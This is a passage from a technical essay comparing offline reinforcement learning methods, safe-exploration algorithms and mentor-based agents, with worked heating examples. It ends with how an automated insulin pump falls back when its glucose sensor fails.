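Apart from errors in the model, a policy's real value is at least its value in the pessimistic copy. The trained policy can fall further short of the best policy if the best policy would need an unknown pair sooner. If that happens after *T* steps, the loss is at most proportional to *γ*ᵀ, where *γ* is the discount factor. When *γ* is 0.99, *γ*ᵀ is about 0.90 for *T* = 10 and 0.007 for *T* = 500.

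Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots, with five logs for each. Every log held a million steps from a partly trained policy, in most cases mixed with noisy or random actions. MOReL had the highest score on 12 of the 20 logs, and the next best method led on 5. On the noise-free logs, MOReL scored 3,642 with the one-legged Hopper, against 2,774 for the best earlier method. With the two-legged HalfCheetah, it scored 6,028, below the best earlier method's 6,209.

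The quality of the log had a larger effect. The four-legged Ant scored 3,663 with a log from the partly trained policy and only 1,001 with a log of random actions. Planning in the learned model without a penalty at first worked about as well as some earlier methods. But for three of the robots, performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement, probably because the search had begun to exploit errors in the model.

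These scores are weaker evidence for the HALT state itself. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that HALT does not appear in MOReL's published code, and that the penalty in the code differs greatly from the one in MOReL's paper. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses an equivalent construction, in which unknown pairs end the imagined run with a reward of zero. This deters the agent only if ordinary rewards are positive.

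### Conservative Q-learning

The other method needs no model of the plant. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the loss that a Q-learning program minimises:

loss = *α* × average of [log Σₐ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, recorded action)] + ½ × average of [*Q*(*s*, recorded action) − target]²

Both averages are over the recorded data. The last term is the ordinary Q-learning loss. In the penalty, the logarithm is close to the highest *Q* in the state, so minimising it pushes high values down. The term after it pushes the recorded action's value up. The number *α* sets the strength of both effects.

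Suppose the log contains only action A in some state, and the current values of A, B and C are 1, 1 and 3. The penalty lowers the value of C with a weight of 0.79 and B with a weight of 0.11, and raises the value of A with a weight of 0.89. The squared error limits how far A can rise above its target. The log has no record of C to counter the penalty, so C's value keeps falling until it is no longer much higher than the others.

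Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough *α* and small enough changes to the policy at each round, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value. This result applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for an individual recorded action can still be too high.

They tested the method on D4RL, a public collection of logs on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. It roughly matched the best earlier methods on logs from a single policy, but its advantage was much larger on mixed logs. On a mixture of random and expert walking, it scored 91.1, and no other method exceeded 2.7. In one medium-sized maze, it scored 61.2 and all the others scored 0. In a separate test using 1% of the recorded play from the Atari game Q*bert, its game score was 14,012, compared with 384 for an earlier method. On one task with a robot hand, copying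 the recorded actions worked better, scoring 56.9 to the method's 40.3.

Neither of the 2020 methods is better on every kind of log. On 12 D4RL logs, Kidambi and colleagues reported average scores of 64.4 for MOReL, 54.9 for conservative Q-learning and 4.1 for a standard algorithm with no pessimism. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two methods on 18 logs and found the opposite order, with 73.7 for conservative Q-learning and 65.1 for MOReL. Those 18 logs include some of pure expert behaviour, which cover very few situations. On the expert log for HalfCheetah, conservative Q-learning scored 97.3 and MOReL 8.4.

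Researchers still build on conservative Q-learning. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that a version of it approaches the best policy as the log grows, if the log covers what that policy does and some further assumptions hold. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train on longer stretches of the log instead of single steps, which reduces excessive pessimism and outperforms single-step methods on the D4RL benchmark.

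### Staying near the log is not acting less

Kumar and colleagues also work out what their penalty does to the final policy. The policy maximises its total reward in a model built from the log, minus a multiple of

*D* = Σₐ π(*a*) × (π(*a*)/π_log(*a*) − 1)

averaged over the states it visits. Here π(*a*) is the probability that the new policy takes action *a*, and π_log(*a*) is the share of the time that the log shows it. Copying the log exactly gives a *D* of zero. The size of the action appears nowhere in the formula.

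Suppose the owner ran the boiler at full power on 90% of cold evenings and gently on the other 10%. A policy that always uses full power then has a *D* of 1/0.9 − 1, or about 0.11, while one that always heats gently has a *D* of 1/0.1 − 1, or 9. The "conservative" penalty on gentle heating is therefore 81 times the penalty on full power, and the agent will heat gently only if the log contains strong evidence that this is better.

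If the records contain no case of anyone switching the boiler off in a frost, both methods discourage doing so. This would have been the right result on the night the pipes froze, but it would have come from the owner's habits rather than any knowledge of pipes. If the owner had always turned the heating off before going away, training on those records would have encouraged the agent to do the same, even when the pipes could freeze.

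In the same way, an agent trained on records of mostly inaction learns to act rarely. Lin and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated trader who must sell a holding before a deadline, using a log in which 80% of the actions were "hold". The existing methods, several of them pessimistic, had difficulty learning a good policy. The paper's own method, which doesn't penalise uncertain values, earned more.

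Of the two 2020 methods, Conservative Q-learning follows the log more closely, because it penalises departures from the recorded frequencies. MOReL penalises an action only if its model is unreliable for that action. If the log shows gentle heating on 10% of a thousand cold evenings, MOReL could treat gentle heating as known and apply no penalty. A designer whose log contains frequent bad decisions and occasional good ones has reason to prefer a rule like MOReL's.

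### Learning again after deployment

All of these methods produce a fixed policy, even though feedback often returns once the agent starts work. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that training should prepare the agent for this.

One of their examples is a driver whose log covers the main roads well but a shorter side street badly. A pessimistic policy always takes the main road, while an adaptive policy starts down the side street and turns back if the traffic is heavy. In another example, the agent has to leave a room with four doors, and a picture indicates which one is unlocked. If the agent misreads the picture, an adaptive policy tries another door, but a fixed policy tries the same locked door for the rest of the episode, however pessimistic its training was.

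A log fits many possible tasks, which agree on everything recorded but differ elsewhere. A Bayesian agent gives each task a probability and maximises its average reward across them. Each new observation changes the probabilities, so the best action depends on what has happened since deployment as well as on the current state. Ghosh and colleagues prove that even the best fixed policy can fall far short of the best adaptive one. The adaptive policy has the same advantage here that a closed-loop policy has over one that ignores future measurements.

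*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the trade-off with a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The log contains only plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the first machine. The Bayesian agent tries the second before settling on one. If the second pays out 10% of the time, ten trial rounds lose an average of 4 of the 50 payouts expected from playing only the first. If it pays out 90% of the time, switching to it permanently gains up to 40 payouts on average.

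Like any probe, this one is worthwhile only if the agent sees the result, which here means the payouts. The driver on the side street only needs to see the traffic, even if no reward arrives.

### The strongest recent results

The same paper scales the Bayesian approach up to robots with an algorithm called NEUBAY. It trains 100 models and uses one of them for each imagined run, so the policy, which has a memory, learns to adapt to whichever model is in use. NEUBAY has no penalty to control overestimation, so it relies on long imagined runs, often of 64 to 512 steps. Each run ends with an estimate of all later rewards, which is the part most prone to error, and the estimate counts for less when the run is longer. At a discount factor of 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256.

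NEUBAY ends a run when its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log. Unlike MOReL, which uses these differences in a similar way, NEUBAY attaches no penalty to them. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold so that runs ended much sooner, the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

The table compares NEUBAY with the best conservative model-based method on each group of logs.

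| Tasks | Logs | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL, robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL, mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The first two scores in the last column are for the method in *VIPO* (2025), which penalises inconsistent value estimates. *VIPO* describes NeoRL's logs as deliberately narrow, because real organisations tend to record cautious, imperfect behaviour. Conservative methods therefore have their clearest lead on the data most like a working business's records, and in mazes, where rewards are rare and the models are poor.

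NEUBAY does well on some kinds of log, though the averages don't show it. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality logs and on 5 of 7 logs of medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 narrow ones. It raised the best known score from 27.9 to 34.1 with a log of random walking, and from 74.1 to 91.3 on one robot-hand task. A narrow log of decent behaviour leaves the agent fewer improvements to discover than a poor log does, and it gives the models little to learn from.

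Lin and colleagues report the highest average for a method without value penalties. Their algorithm, PSPO, draws its imagined steps from several models, favouring those most consistent with its current value estimates. It averaged 91.2 on 18 D4RL logs, against 88.2 for the best pessimistic method tested. The difference is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. On the 12 logs that PSPO shares with the first row of the table, its average is 84.0, almost equal to the conservative method's 83.6.

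PSPO, which Lin and colleagues call "pessimism-free", still includes a term that keeps the learned policy close to the one that produced the log. Removing that term lowered the score on every log, by 5% to 79%. PSPO's results are therefore evidence against penalising every uncertain value, but they also support staying close to recorded behaviour.

A very pessimistic value function can also generalise better than a mildly pessimistic one if it respects the symmetries of the task, as Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) prove in *Generalization in offline RL*. For example, a robot arm may face the same problem from every angle while the log covers only some of them. An ordinary penalty then treats equivalent movements differently, and correcting that can matter more than reducing the penalty.

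### Choosing how cautious to be without a test

The right amount of pessimism varies from log to log. Adding a light penalty to NEUBAY barely changed its average D4RL score, and a heavy one cut it from 80.1 to 57.4, but on one Hopper log a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each log by testing policies in the real environment, and they note that researchers tune competing methods the same way.

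An agent that truly had only past records could not do this. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that without such tests, nobody can realistically tune how closely a policy should follow the log, and proposes letting the user adjust this while the policy runs. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses earlier work on unreported tests of this kind, which found that a method's performance changes with how many tests are allowed. The scores on both sides therefore probably overstate the results a hospital or factory would get on its first attempt.

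The case for adaptive training is good if the agent will receive feedback after deployment and can survive a few mistakes, especially when the log is poor or mixed. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add that a pessimistic policy can be hard to improve later because it almost never takes the actions whose value it needs to learn. This is a position paper with no new experiments. The case for adaptive training is much weaker if no feedback will return or the first mistake could be fatal, and NEUBAY's own guidelines suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical.

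## An agent that may try only what it can show to be safe

Past records may be too limited to show which actions are harmless, and an agent whose first mistake could be fatal can't find out by trying everything. It can still learn while acting if it tries only actions it can first show to be safe. It can start with an action known to be safe and gradually extend to others, check before each experiment that it will have a safe way out, or ask someone who knows better. These methods depend on different signals, so losing feedback affects each one differently.

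### Widening a safe set

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for choosing among many settings when some are harmful and nobody knows exactly which. It needs a safety measure, a number that must stay above a threshold, and at least one setting already known to be safe. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the safety measure for every setting, with a confidence interval that is narrow near settings the agent has tried and wide far from them.

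SafeOpt also assumes a smoothness bound *L*, the most that the safety measure can change per unit of distance between two settings. If the lower end of the confidence interval at setting *x* is *l*(*x*), another setting *x*′ counts as safe when

*l*(*x*) − *L* × (distance from *x* to *x*′) ≥ threshold

Suppose a water pipe on an outside wall of the invented house must stay at 4 °C or above. The weather is steady at −12 °C, and the agent is searching for the lowest boiler share that keeps the pipe safe. The owner knows that 60% is enough. The pipe is 2 °C colder than the indoor air, but the agent doesn't know this. It has only a smoothness bound, which says that changing the share by one percentage point changes the pipe's temperature by at most 0.5 °C. It holds each setting for two days to let the temperature settle, then takes a reading with a margin of error of 1 °C. To keep the arithmetic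 simple, suppose every reading happens to be exact.

| Trial | Boiler share | Pipe temperature | Lower bound | Lowest share now shown to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10 °C | 9 °C | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 6 °C | 5 °C | 48% |
| 3 | 48% | 5.2 °C | 4.2 °C | 47.6% |

After the first trial, the lower bound is 5 °C above the threshold, enough for a move of ten percentage points. The steps then get shorter. With a 1 °C margin of error, the agent can never get below 47.5%, although the real limit is 45%. Four readings at the same setting would halve that margin and let the agent reach about 46.25%.

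Among the settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set if measured, SafeOpt tests the one with the widest confidence interval. Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that picks the most promising setting in the safe set. On simulated problems, the simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it ignored poor-looking settings at the edge of the safe set, which the agent had to test before it could move beyond them.

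With a probability the designer chooses, SafeOpt tries only safe settings and, after enough trials, finds one within *ε* of the best it can safely reach. Halving *ε* takes at least four times as many trials. SafeOpt will never find a better setting that lies beyond a band of dangerous ones. It also needs a safe setting to start from. Sometimes one is already known, as when *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) tunes the controller of a small four-rotor aircraft. With a new drug or an unfamiliar machine, finding the first safe setting may be most of the problem.

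The 2015 tests on real data used data that had already been collected. In one, SafeOpt recommended films to people who had already rated them, with the average rating as the threshold. For one viewer, an algorithm with no safety rule recommended a film below the threshold on its fourth try, while SafeOpt's first four were all above it. Another test used a model fitted to 351 stimulations of the spinal cords of injured rats, where a bad choice of electrodes is often painful. SafeOpt made very few unsafe choices in either test. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues later used a successor to SafeOpt in clinical experiments on spinal cord therapy (*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, 2018).

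The agent's safety depends on the bounds being right. If the designer of the heating agent had set *L* at 0.2 °C per point when the true figure is 0.4 °C, the agent would have certified every share down to 35% as safe after its first reading. The pipe settles at 0 °C at that share, so the agent could have frozen it on the second trial. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* objects to smoothness bounds because they add another critical number for someone to choose, and relies on the Gaussian process alone. Sui and colleagues also allow this approach, but the Gaussian process includes assumptions about how quickly the safety measure can vary, and a wrong assumption can do the same damage.

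### When the readings stop

Suppose the sensor on the pipe fails after the third trial. If the weather stays the same, what the agent has established remains true. The safe set no longer changes, so the agent can keep using 48% indefinitely and only has to stop trying new settings.

Now suppose the weather becomes changeable on the day the sensor fails, so that the pipe's temperature at any setting can rise or fall by up to 0.5 °C a day. Every lower bound then has to drop by 0.5 °C a day, and the safe set shrinks.

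| Days without a reading | Lower bound at 60% | Shares still shown to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 °C | 47.6% to 70% |
| 1 | 8.5 °C | 49% to 69% |
| 5 | 6.5 °C | 55% to 65% |
| 8 | 5 °C | 58% to 62% |
| 10 | 4 °C | 60% only |
| 11 | 3.5 °C | none |

The set shrinks towards the setting with the largest margin, which here means burning more fuel. An agent using 48% has to increase it to 49% after one day and to 55% after five. More heat makes a pipe warmer, but SafeOpt's rule doesn't use that fact, so the set also loses the higher shares. An agent that expects an eight-day outage could move to 58% at the start and stay there.

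*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) builds this kind of shrinking into an algorithm called TVSafeOpt. At every step, the algorithm widens the confidence intervals by the most the world could have changed, and subtracts one further step's change as a margin. If the safe set becomes empty, the algorithm ends. That is reasonable for a search, but it leaves the boiler without a setting. Somebody still has to choose a fallback action, and turning the boiler off would be a bad choice in this weather.

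The original SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set, so in a drifting world it can keep using one that has become dangerous. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, the starting point became unsafe at times, but SafeOpt kept it in the safe set. They then compared SafeOpt with TVSafeOpt on a simulated station with three gas compressors, where demand and wear changed over time. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and the total shortfall from the best possible performance was 74.9% larger. Some unsafe settings remained, which suggests that the theorem's assumptions did not fully hold in that test. One of those assumptions is a known limit on how fast the world changes, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such limits are hard to estimate in practice.

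### A checked escape route

SafeOpt treats each trial as separate, so a setting tried today doesn't affect which settings are available tomorrow. But an experiment on a moving vehicle needs a safe way to end, because a manoeuvre that is safe for two seconds may leave the vehicle heading for a wall with no room to brake.

Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, present a program that enforces this, called Dual-gatekeeper. The vehicle has an unknown property, such as its air drag or its tyres' grip on the road, and the program keeps an interval of values consistent with the data so far. A wide interval forces the vehicle to go slowly, since a safe plan has to work for every value in it. A manoeuvre that narrows the interval can therefore save time later. Each time the program replans, it does the following:

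1. It draws up several exploratory manoeuvres of different lengths and pairs each with a backup plan. Every exploratory plan ends by switching to its backup.
2. It checks both plans in each pair against the remaining uncertainty, and discards the pair if either fails.
3. It discards any pair whose exploration would exceed a budget for predicted extra cost.
4. From the remaining pairs, it carries out the manoeuvre that should narrow the interval most, with a preference for short ones.

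If no pair passes, the vehicle follows a backup plan without exploring. If no backup passes either, the vehicle continues with the plan it committed to earlier, which already includes a switch to a backup. At the start there is no earlier plan, so the program reports that the task is infeasible and ends. Like SafeOpt, the method needs a safe starting point.

The paper tests two versions in simulation. In one, a small aircraft with unknown drag had to reach a goal past obstacles, and its plans had to be safe for every possible drag value and every disturbance up to a set size. In the other, a race car with unknown grip had to complete a lap. The program simulated each of the car's plans 1,000 times with random grip and disturbances, and accepted the plan if the estimated chance of failure, including a statistical margin, was below 5%. The table compares the times with those of three other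 methods: one never updates its interval, one updates it from whatever data normal driving or flying produces, and one gives the planner a constant reward for collecting information.

| Test | No learning | Learning from normal operation | Constant reward for information | Dual-gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, first course | 18.68 s | 10.78 s | 13.98 s | 9.96 s |
| Aircraft, second course | 16.00 s | 11.76 s | 11.96 s | 11.64 s |
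| Aircraft, third course | 15.94 s | 11.70 s | 11.92 s | 11.54 s |
| Race car, one lap | 244.85 s | 77.10 s | 77.90 s | 76.40 s |

Most of the improvement comes from learning, even without deliberate exploration. Exploring deliberately saves a further 8% on the first course but only about 1% in the other tests. The car spent 10.5 seconds of its lap on exploratory manoeuvres, compared with 71 seconds or more under a constant reward, and used 0.66 of a budget of 8. The results support exploring only when it uses little time and budget and is checked, but they don't show much benefit from it in these tasks.

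The guarantee for the car is also weaker than it may sound, because each tolerance for failure applies to only one replanning step. If twenty successive plans each had an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 64%. In a further test on a slippery track, Naveed and colleagues ran the program at three tolerances. At 1%, it chose a plan that had never failed in 1,000 simulations, and the car stayed within its limits for the eight-second test. At 5% and 10%, it chose plans that had failed 22 and 66 times, and the car exceeded its tyre-force limit both times. Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

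### What the backup has to sense

In Dual-gatekeeper, the checked backup depends on the signal as much as the experiment does, so it is not an ideal protection against losing that signal. The paper assumes that the program observes the vehicle's full state perfectly at all times, and both backups use those observations. The aircraft's backup corrects any deviation from the planned path, which keeps the aircraft inside a corridor that the program has already checked. The car's backup steers the car slowly along the centre of the track.

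Without position readings, a car travelling at 20 metres a second with a heading error of one degree drifts about 35 centimetres sideways every second. After five seconds it is 1.7 metres off its line and can no longer carry out its backup plan of following the centre of the track. The program verified that plan for unknown grip but not for missing sensors.

Losing only the information about grip is much less serious. The paper assumes that the unknown property stays constant for the whole mission, so an interval based on old data remains valid, much like SafeOpt's frozen set. Rain would invalidate the interval, because the real grip might then be below its lower end.

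To protect a vehicle against a sensor failure, the designer would need a backup that works without the sensor, such as a brake that engages by itself, and would have to check that it is safe from every state the vehicle could be in when the sensor fails. The vehicle could then try an exploratory manoeuvre only if it could stop safely without the sensor at every point in the manoeuvre. This would rule out many manoeuvres that the published program accepts.

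### Asking someone who knows

SafeOpt needs a smooth safety measure, and Dual-gatekeeper needs equations that are correct except for a few unknown numbers, but some problems have neither. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which before it acts. Being more cautious or bolder does not help the agent choose, but a person who knows the answer can help.

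*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns partly from such a person, called a mentor. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates from experience. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, such as 95%. It then judges each plan by its expected reward in whichever of these models the plan does worst, and chooses the plan with the highest result.

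Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%. An agent with the setting at 95% considers the first three. If plan A is worth 0.9 in the first two models and 0.1 in the third, while plan B is worth 0.4 in all of them, the agent prefers B. With the setting at 80%, it would consider only the first two and prefer A.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has to decide when to let the mentor act. At each step it randomly draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour, according to their probabilities, and estimates the value of following the mentor if both were true. It hands over to the mentor if this estimate exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the worst-case value of its plan is 0.4 and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent hands over with a probability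 of 25% when the estimate is 0.9 and 5% when it is 0.5. The agent also hands over whenever the worst-case value of its best plan is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run this agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of it handing over to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event the designer chooses from a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as high as the designer likes, never cause that event's first occurrence. If the pipes in the house had never burst, the agent would probably never cause the first burst, even if nobody had told it what a burst pipe was. The mentor might still cause one, and the theorem doesn't cover a second burst. The theorem also applies to welcome events, so the same pessimism can keep the agent from making a harmless improvement that nobody has tried.

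These results require the agent's lists to include both the true world and the mentor's true behaviour. If the lists are long enough to make that plausible, no real computer can do the calculation. The agent is a theoretical ideal that shows what this kind of caution could achieve.

### How many questions are enough

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that needs no model of the world and never sees a reward. At each step it observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who immediately shows it the right action. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. Because the chances multiply, a 0.1% risk at each step leaves less than one chance in 20,000 of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 steps.

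The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent whose questions become rarer over time is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides situations into many small groups, chosen so that knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. An agent that rarely asks will never have asked about most groups, so it has to guess in them, and the risks add up.

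The positive result needs two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. The second is that copying what the mentor did in a slightly different situation adds only a slight risk. The agent learns the mentor's rule by asking at random moments. It also asks whenever a situation is too far from any in which the mentor has shown the action the agent is about to take. For example, a heating agent that had asked about evenings at −3 °C and −5 °C could act alone at −4 °C but would ask at −15 °C.

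Under these assumptions, the share of steps on which the agent asks and its added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, both go to zero over time. The rate depends on *n*, the number of features that describe a situation. Over *T* steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of steps with questions is at most *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)) and the added risk is at most *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1)). The table gives these two expressions for a million steps.

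| Features, *n* | Share of steps with a question | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |

These figures show how quickly the guarantee weakens as situations become more complicated. With ten features, an agent could ask on most of a million steps and still have no useful assurance of safety. The figures are not predictions, since the constants could make the bounds much larger and a real agent could do better than its bound.

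An agent could also avoid catastrophe and still do its job badly. The 2025 paper proves that an agent of this type can approach its mentor's total reward in a world with irreversible actions and no resets, again while asking for help less and less. It compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and chose their own actions throughout. This test is stricter than those in many earlier results, including Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee, which judge the agent only from wherever it has ended up. An agent already in "Hell" would pass that weaker test, because no one could do better from there.

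### When the mentor doesn't answer

In all of these models, the mentor answers before anything else happens. None of them defines what the agent does if no answer comes. The rule a designer should add for that case depends on why the agent asked.

Cohen and Hutter's agent usually hands control to its mentor because the mentor might do better than the agent's own cautious plan. If the mentor is silent, the agent could still follow that plan, losing mainly a chance to learn. But when it hands over because its best plan has a worst-case value of zero, every other plan is worth zero in the worst case too, so its rule ranks them all equally and would pick one arbitrarily. Similarly, the agent in the 2024 paper can act on what it has learned so far if nobody answers one of its random questions, but if nobody answers a question about an unfamiliar situation, it has no bound on the harm its action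 could do. A mentor's silence is therefore most dangerous when the agent knows the least, and someone has to choose a fallback action for those moments in advance.

Waiting is safe only if the situation will not get worse in the meantime. If a heating agent asked its owner a question on the cold night and left the boiler off until it got an answer, the house would freeze in about nine hours. A vehicle that stops in traffic until a person confirms its next move can also become a hazard. Because waiting has its own risks, a designer has to check it like any other action.

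Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe. The same argument applies if the mentor is safe but often away, unless the agent has a fallback that is safe for as long as the mentor might be gone.

### Which signal each guarantee needs

| Method | Signal the guarantee needs | If that signal stops |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt in a constant world | None for settings already shown to be safe; readings of the safety measure to add new ones | The safe set stays as it is |
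| TVSafeOpt in a drifting world | Regular readings of the safety measure | The safe set shrinks, and the program ends when it is empty |
| Dual-gatekeeper | The vehicle's full state at every moment | The vehicle can't carry out either plan as checked |
| Cohen and Hutter's agent | Observations, rewards and the mentor's action whenever it hands over | Undefined |
| The agents of Plaut and colleagues | The current situation and the mentor's answer to every question | Undefined |

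A designer should therefore choose the method that depends on the signal least likely to fail. A heating controller with an unreliable thermometer and steady conditions can rely on a frozen safe set. Asking for help is least useful to a software agent when it works overnight without its supervisor. An agent that expected this could ask beforehand about situations likely to come up overnight, but the mentor models allow questions only about the agent's current situation.

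## An insulin pump that loses its glucose sensor

An automated insulin pump can lose its sensor while its wearer is asleep, so it needs a fallback that doesn't depend on anyone answering an alarm. That fallback can't be to stop delivering insulin, because the wearer needs it day and night.

Type 1 diabetes destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up glucose from the blood. The liver releases glucose day and night, so patients need a steady background supply of insulin, called basal insulin, and a larger dose, called a bolus, with each meal. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Blood glucose is the plant, each reading is an outcome signal, and the gain is how much a unit of insulin lowers glucose.

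These systems work well when all their parts are working. *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review, describes a trial in which adults with one such system, the Omnipod 5, spent 61% of the time in the recommended glucose range, compared with 44% in the control group.

### Why neither zero nor full delivery is neutral

Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures and unconsciousness, and can kill within hours. With too little insulin, the body burns fat instead of glucose and produces acids called ketones. If these build up, they cause ketoacidosis, which is also life-threatening. It can begin within hours in pump users, because pumps deliver only fast-acting insulin, which leaves no long-lasting supply in the body.

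Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, name over- and under-dosing as the main hazards. A pump can withhold further doses, but it can't remove insulin it has already delivered. Even fast-acting insulin takes about 90 minutes to reach its strongest effect and can keep working for up to eight hours.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the fallback matters. Suppose that a sleeping man needs 0.8 units of insulin an hour to keep his glucose steady. Each extra unit eventually lowers his glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, and each missing unit raises it by the same amount. His sensor reads 7 mmol/L when it fails, and it stays out for five hours. The usual target range is 3.9 to 10 mmol/L. The last column gives his glucose once all the insulin has acted, if he eats nothing and nobody intervenes.

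| Response | Insulin over five hours | Eventual glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 units | 17 mmol/L |
| Preset rate, 25% too low | 3 units | 9.5 mmol/L |
| Preset rate, correct | 4 units | 7 mmol/L |
| Preset rate, 25% too high | 5 units | 4.5 mmol/L |
| Hold the last rate, which was double the correct one | 8 units | Below zero by this formula, meaning a life-threatening low |

The last rate might have been double his usual rate because the algorithm was correcting a high reading, or it might equally have been zero, in which case holding it would be the same as stopping. Stopping and holding the last command each suit some systems in control theory, but both are dangerous for this man over five hours, and even a poorly chosen preset rate is much safer. Over 20 minutes the choice hardly matters, because stopping or doubling his insulin for that long would eventually move his glucose by only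 about 0.7 mmol/L.

### The 20-minute rule

The Omnipod 5 pump is a small pod that sticks to the skin. Its algorithm runs on the pod, which receives sensor readings by Bluetooth. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the rules for lost readings in its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the pod's software.

In normal operation, the software recalculates the dose every five minutes. If it receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, or while a new sensor is warming up, it enters a state called "Automated: Limited", in which the pump delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal rate. Full automation resumes with the next valid reading, without any action by the wearer. A later FDA *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, which covers the extension of the software's use to adults with type 2 diabetes, describes the same rule.

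The words "no more than" make the preset rate a maximum. A guide on the Omnipod website instead describes the fallback as a fixed rate based on recent insulin delivery. The two descriptions are compatible if the pod uses the recent rate but never exceeds the preset one. A maximum favours giving too little insulin over giving too much. This is usually the safer error during a short gap in sensor readings, because severe low blood sugar can develop faster than ketoacidosis, but it becomes less safe as the gap gets longer.

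Blauw and colleagues advise that an algorithm should tolerate a few missing readings. Radio waves travel poorly through water, and therefore through the human body, so readings can go missing whenever the wearer's body comes between the sensor and the pump. The Omnipod guide recommends wearing the pod and the sensor on the same side of the body to keep them connected. If readings are still missing after 10 to 20 minutes, Blauw and colleagues advise that the algorithm should switch to a fallback, such as the patient's own basal rate, and an alarm should warn the patient, who should always be able to tell whether automation is working.

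### When insulin seems to have no effect

A sensor can also keep sending wrong readings, and a pump can keep running without getting insulin into the body. The 20-minute rule detects neither problem, because the readings still arrive. The Omnipod 5 has a separate rule for when its actions don't have the expected effect. If the algorithm has delivered the maximum dose or suspended delivery for too long, the system sounds an "Automated Delivery Restriction" alarm and enters the limited state.

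Long periods at maximum delivery have at least two possible explanations, which call for opposite responses. The infusion site, where insulin enters the body, may be leaking or blocked, so the wearer gets too little insulin despite the high dose. Or the sensor may be reading too high, so the wearer gets far too much. A long suspension may also mean either that the wearer's glucose really is low or that the sensor is reading too low. Blauw and colleagues note that pressure on a sensor can lower its readings for 15 to 30 minutes, mostly at night.

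The algorithm can't settle this from the same readings that led to the problem, so the wearer has to check with a separate blood test. According to the guide, clearing the alarm puts the pump into manual mode, and the wearer can switch automation back on after at least five minutes. After a gap in the readings, by contrast, automation returns by itself. This is a practical form of asking for help, and unlike the mentor models in the last section, it includes a rule for the time before anyone answers.

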